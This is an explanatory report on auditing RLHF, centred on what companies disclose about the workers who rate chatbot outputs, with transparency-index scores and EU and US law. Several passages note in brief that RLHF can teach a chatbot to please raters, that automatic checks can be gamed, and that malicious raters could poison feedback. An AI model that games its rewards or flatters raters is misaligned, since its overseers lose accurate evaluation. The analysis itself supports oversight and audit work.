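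Casper and colleagues write in the survey's closing discussion that because RLHF optimizes for human approval, many of its failures will tend to be ones that people struggle to notice. This is why the items specific to RLHF deserve an auditor's time. A chatbot that has learned to please its raters looks fine to people like them, so to find its mistakes, an auditor needs to know who the raters were and what they were likely to miss.

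### Why not just test the finished model?

Testing a chatbot's answers seems more direct than finding out who trained it, since users deal with the chatbot itself. Google made a similar argument when it lobbied the European Union in 2021. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

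Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because testing a particular system provides concrete evidence about it. Documents can describe a process that the company didn't follow, or one that turned out not to matter. But Cen and Alur leave open when auditors need more than black-box access.

If test results conflict with evidence about the raters, the test results should usually count for more. A chatbot that gives sound advice on ibuprofen in 1,000 varied conversations is probably good at it, whoever its raters were. But even with no failures in 1,000 independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 bad answers per million conversations. That estimate also applies only to conversations like those tested.

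The survey points out that developers usually evaluate a reward model by training a chatbot with it and asking people whether they approve of the results. Human approval is both the training signal and the test, so the same mistakes can go unnoticed in both. An auditor who knows that the original raters had no medical training can hire pharmacists to judge the test. Without that information, the auditor might recruit similar people and get a reassuring result.

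### Privacy and contracts

Companies have two legitimate reasons to withhold information about the people who give their AI systems feedback. Workers may not want strangers to know what they do, and the vendors that employ them may treat their own methods as trade secrets.

Group totals address most of the privacy concern, but small categories can still identify people. If a table shows one pharmacist in Nairobi among 40 raters, her colleagues will know who she is. Statistical agencies merge or hide such categories, and AI companies could do the same. An optional, anonymous survey like OpenAI's in 2020 also protects workers, but its results may be skewed if few of them answer.

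Vendor contracts are a weaker excuse, because the AI company signs them and can ask for a clause that lets an auditor see the records. Existing contracts may take time to change, and a small developer may have little bargaining power. But a company that can't find out how its vendor chose the raters can't have checked them for expertise or malice, and an auditor should record that as a finding.

### When models give the feedback

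The most serious objection is that feedback workers matter less than they did in 2023. A company can replace them with AI feedback, or with a program when the result can be checked automatically, for example by comparing a math answer with the known solution or running code against tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, relied heavily on such checks to train its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025. For open-ended requests, though, it still used reward models meant to capture human preferences.

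That split is unsurprising, because no program can check whether a warning about ibuprofen is clear without being alarming. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference data as expensive and complicated to collect, but so rich that training on it is hard to replace. Automatic checks can also reward the wrong thing, as the simple tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment did.

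Casper and colleagues anticipated AI feedback and argued that it "still fundamentally depends on humans". People produce the data that the rating model learned from, write its prompts and decide how to use its ratings. This is true, but it only partly justifies the disclosure item on feedback workers. If a company employee writes one page of rules and a model applies them to a million answers, the auditor should care more about that employee and those rules than about the age of the remaining raters.

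The survey also notes that models can share failures that people don't have, such as weakness to certain adversarial inputs. An odd phrase will rarely mislead all of a hundred workers, but it may mislead a single rating model every time. To fill the list's gap on AI feedback, an auditor would need to know which model gave the feedback, what instructions it had, what share of the ratings it produced, and how often qualified people disagreed with it.

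## How the proposals were received

Researchers have used the survey's catalogue of problems more than its disclosure list. Casper and colleagues wrote the catalogue to give practitioners a shared understanding of RLHF's problems and to point researchers to open questions. They presented the survey as a poster in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Lawmakers, labor advocates and academics have also pressed companies for facts about feedback workers, but largely for reasons other than the survey's.

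### Use and criticism by researchers

Later authors tend to cite the survey for a particular problem with RLHF or for a figure. Lodoen and Orchard, for instance, repeat its figure on OpenAI's Filipino and Bangladeshi workers. The 2024 paper on audits does build on the argument for disclosure, but it shares four authors with the survey.

The form of the list may partly explain this. Researchers can test a claim that malicious workers might poison feedback, but they can do little with a recommendation that companies describe how they selected their workers except wait for the companies to act.

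In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues (2025) criticize RLHF on different grounds. They argue that the three goals in their title are vague and conflict with each other, and that better engineering can't settle the ethical questions these goals raise. From this point of view, the survey's treatment of workers looks narrow. It classes the selection of representative people as a tractable problem, as if everyone agreed on whom the workers should represent, and it gives fairness to workers a single paragraph. The criticism is only partly fair, because the survey does count conflicting values as a fundamental problem. But an outsider with a complete description of the raters would still not know who decided what they should reward, or whether the public had any say.

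### The labor-rights case

In September 2023, two months after the survey appeared, Senator Ed Markey, Representative Pramila Jayapal and other US lawmakers wrote to nine technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company. They asked about the pay and working conditions of the people who label data and rate outputs for AI systems. The lawmakers were mainly concerned with how the workers were treated, but they also warned that poor conditions could make AI systems less accurate and more biased.

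That warning resembles the survey's point about workers who cut corners when paid per example. The lawmakers concluded that companies should answer questions about pay, but Casper and colleagues left pay off their list.

The labor-rights case also needs less evidence. If raters earn too little to live on, or read violent material all day without support, the public has a reason to know, even if the chatbot's quality is unaffected. The safety case for disclosing pay depends on pay affecting the feedback, and nobody has yet tested that properly. An advocate who relies on both arguments should make them separately, because an experiment showing that badly paid workers give good ratings would defeat only the safety argument.

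### An index of what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled since 2023, is the closest thing to a public measure of these disclosures. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot.) They give each developer a point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators have covered data labor from the start, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* uses the disclosure of wages as its example of an indicator.

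The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies and included three indicators about the people who produce training data. To earn all three points, a company must name its five largest sources of new human-generated data, publish the instructions it gives them, and disclose how the workers are paid, where they are and what protections they have. Ratings of model outputs count as human-generated data.

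These indicators have little in common with the survey's list:

| Fact about feedback workers | 2023 disclosure list | 2025 worker indicators |
|---|---|---|
| How the company selected and trained them | Yes | No |
| How consistent their ratings are | Yes | No |
| Defenses against data poisoning | Yes, if the public can contribute | No |
| Which teams or vendors supply the data | No | Yes |
| What instructions they receive | Not explicitly | Yes |
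| Pay | No | Yes |
| Countries | Not explicitly | Yes, any with at least 25% of the workers |
| Labor protections | No | Yes |

A company could therefore satisfy one list and ignore most of the other. The index team's sample answer describes an invented developer that pays its own annotators in the United States $20 an hour and uses a vendor that pays contractors in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month, with protections for those who handle toxic material. That would be useful to a labor inspector, but an auditor of a health chatbot would still not know whether any of these people could recognize a dangerous drug combination.

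The restriction to the five largest sources also makes more sense for labor than for safety. It covers most of the workforce, but it could leave out a panel of 20 pharmacists who rated all the answers about medicines. And a company can earn the point for labor practices by disclosing that it doesn't know what they are. Giving credit for that admission can be reasonable in a transparency index, but a safety auditor would see it as a warning sign.

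The overlap with the survey seems to be a coincidence that comes from covering the same subject. Wan and colleagues cite research and journalism on data labor, including Gray and Suri's book *Ghost Work* and an account by a Syrian refugee in Lebanon of how refugees there train AI. They thank Stephen Casper for reviewing the 2025 indicators, but the only work of his they cite is a 2025 paper on accounting for the cost and computing power of AI.

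### The scores

The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Some of this movement reflects changes in measurement. Part of the 2024 rise came from companies stating that they used no human labor to create training data, which is informative but does not describe anyone's working conditions. In 2025 the team replaced 55 indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several of the rest stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page.

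Part of the decline was probably real. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025, and some withheld facts they had published before. In 2024, for example, Meta disclosed its instructions for creating data, but it did not do so for its newer model.

Companies scored worst on the 34 indicators about the resources they use to build their models, which include the three on workers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of those 34 points. At least six of the 13 companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney) scored zero on the worker indicators. IBM earned all three points. AI21 Labs missed only one of the 12 indicators on acquiring data, so it must have earned at least two of the three worker points.

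IBM's result shows that a company can publish these facts and stay in business. (The Stanford center that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and with Google, which scored far lower. Wan and colleagues say these ties didn't affect the scores.) But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, as do AI21 Labs and Writer, the other two high scorers. Such companies earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want assurances about training data because they take on some of the model's risks, while ordinary consumers can do less with the information. If so, pressure from customers works, but it is weakest for the chatbots that most people use. Amazon is a partial exception, because it also sells mainly to businesses but earned only two of the 12 points on acquiring data.

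Companies were more open about some of the survey's general safety items than about those specific to RLHF. Nine of the 13 disclosed which risks they had considered, and five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. Four evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results when it came out. These disclosures resemble the survey's items on expected risks, external audits and tests of the policy, but companies would have had reasons to publish them without the survey.

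### What three companies say about their workers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledge that people help train their models, but they give different reasons, or none, for not describing those people.

OpenAI discloses the least. It prepared the answers in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The report quotes o3's system card, the document a company publishes about a model's training and safety tests, which mentions information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The sources of human data, the instructions and the labor practices are all marked "Not disclosed". Yet OpenAI's researchers had published surveys of their workers' demographics in 2020 and 2022.

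Anthropic discloses more, though the index team had to compile the company's report from public documents. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it hires workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection is the kind of feedback RLHF uses. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, and its contracts require vendors to meet minimum standards for workers' wellbeing. The team found this informative about protections but withheld the point because Anthropic gave no pay figures. The team also gave no point for instructions, because it couldn't tell whether Anthropic still used those it had published in its earlier RLHF research.

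Anthropic says that further details about its data sources are proprietary. This is plausible for a long rating guide, which may contain years of judgment about what makes a good answer. But a competitor would probably gain little from knowing which countries the raters live in or what share of them have medical training.

Google objects on security grounds, saying in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which covers Gemini 2.5, that detailed reporting on training data gives attackers "a roadmap" for reconstructing or manipulating it. The survey's own concern about malicious workers partly supports this, since someone who wants to corrupt the feedback would first need to know which vendor to apply to. The argument is much weaker against disclosing pay, protections and group totals, and it gives no reason to withhold the vendors' names from an auditor bound by confidentiality.

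Google points to guidelines that it developed with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies. Under these guidelines, project teams should pay above the local living wage, run a pilot before each project, verify their instructions and communicate clearly with workers. Teams should also "identify appropriate workers for the desired task", which is close to the survey's concern with selection. But this is a company-wide policy, and Google doesn't say whom it considered appropriate to rate Gemini's answers or how it checked. The index team gave Google no points here.

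All three reports describe models from 2025, which the companies have since replaced. A later document from Google shows little change. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, dated July 2, 2026, covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. It mentions "human-preference data" and, under other sources, data that Google obtains "directly from its workforce". It doesn't disclose who supplied the preferences, where those people were, what they earned or what instructions they received. This single summary covers at least eight models, so readers can't tell whether the pool of raters changed between them.

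### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose information about feedback workers, but mainly to regulators. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including how they obtained and selected their training data, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, includes a documentation form that also covers the methods and resources used to annotate data. Rating a chatbot's answers is a kind of annotation, so a regulator could reasonably expect some account of the raters. The form has no specific questions about the raters' expertise, their pay or how much they agree with each other, and a company might think it enough to name a vendor and a software tool.

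By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the whole code, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and xAI had signed part of it. Wan and colleagues note that the code encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document, but can't oblige them to, because the Act itself demands little disclosure to the public. (One of the index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, also helped to write the code.)

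The main public requirement is the training-data summary. The official template divides data into public datasets, private datasets from third parties, material collected from the web, user data, synthetic data and everything else. It has no category for human feedback. A company can mention human feedback in a general description or under "other sources", as Google did. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to raise future transparency scores, so they aligned their indicators with the template. Any improvement is likely to be in disclosure about websites and datasets much more than about raters.

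California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. None of this information has to concern feedback workers. The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It would usually not protect a contract rater who knew that a company had exaggerated its raters' qualifications.

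New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires companies to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't require them to describe their raters either. Under both laws, a company might choose to discuss RLHF as one of its safeguards, and a thorough account would then include the people who gave the feedback, but neither law requires that detail.

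Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside AI labs. This could help with facts that companies refuse to publish, since Anthropic's concern about competitors hardly applies to an evaluator who must keep its secrets. But an evaluator testing a model for dangerous capabilities has no particular reason to ask who rated its answers, and many of the records belong to outside vendors. To cover feedback collection, the law would have to give evaluators authority to examine how a company trained its model and require the company to obtain its vendors' records for them.
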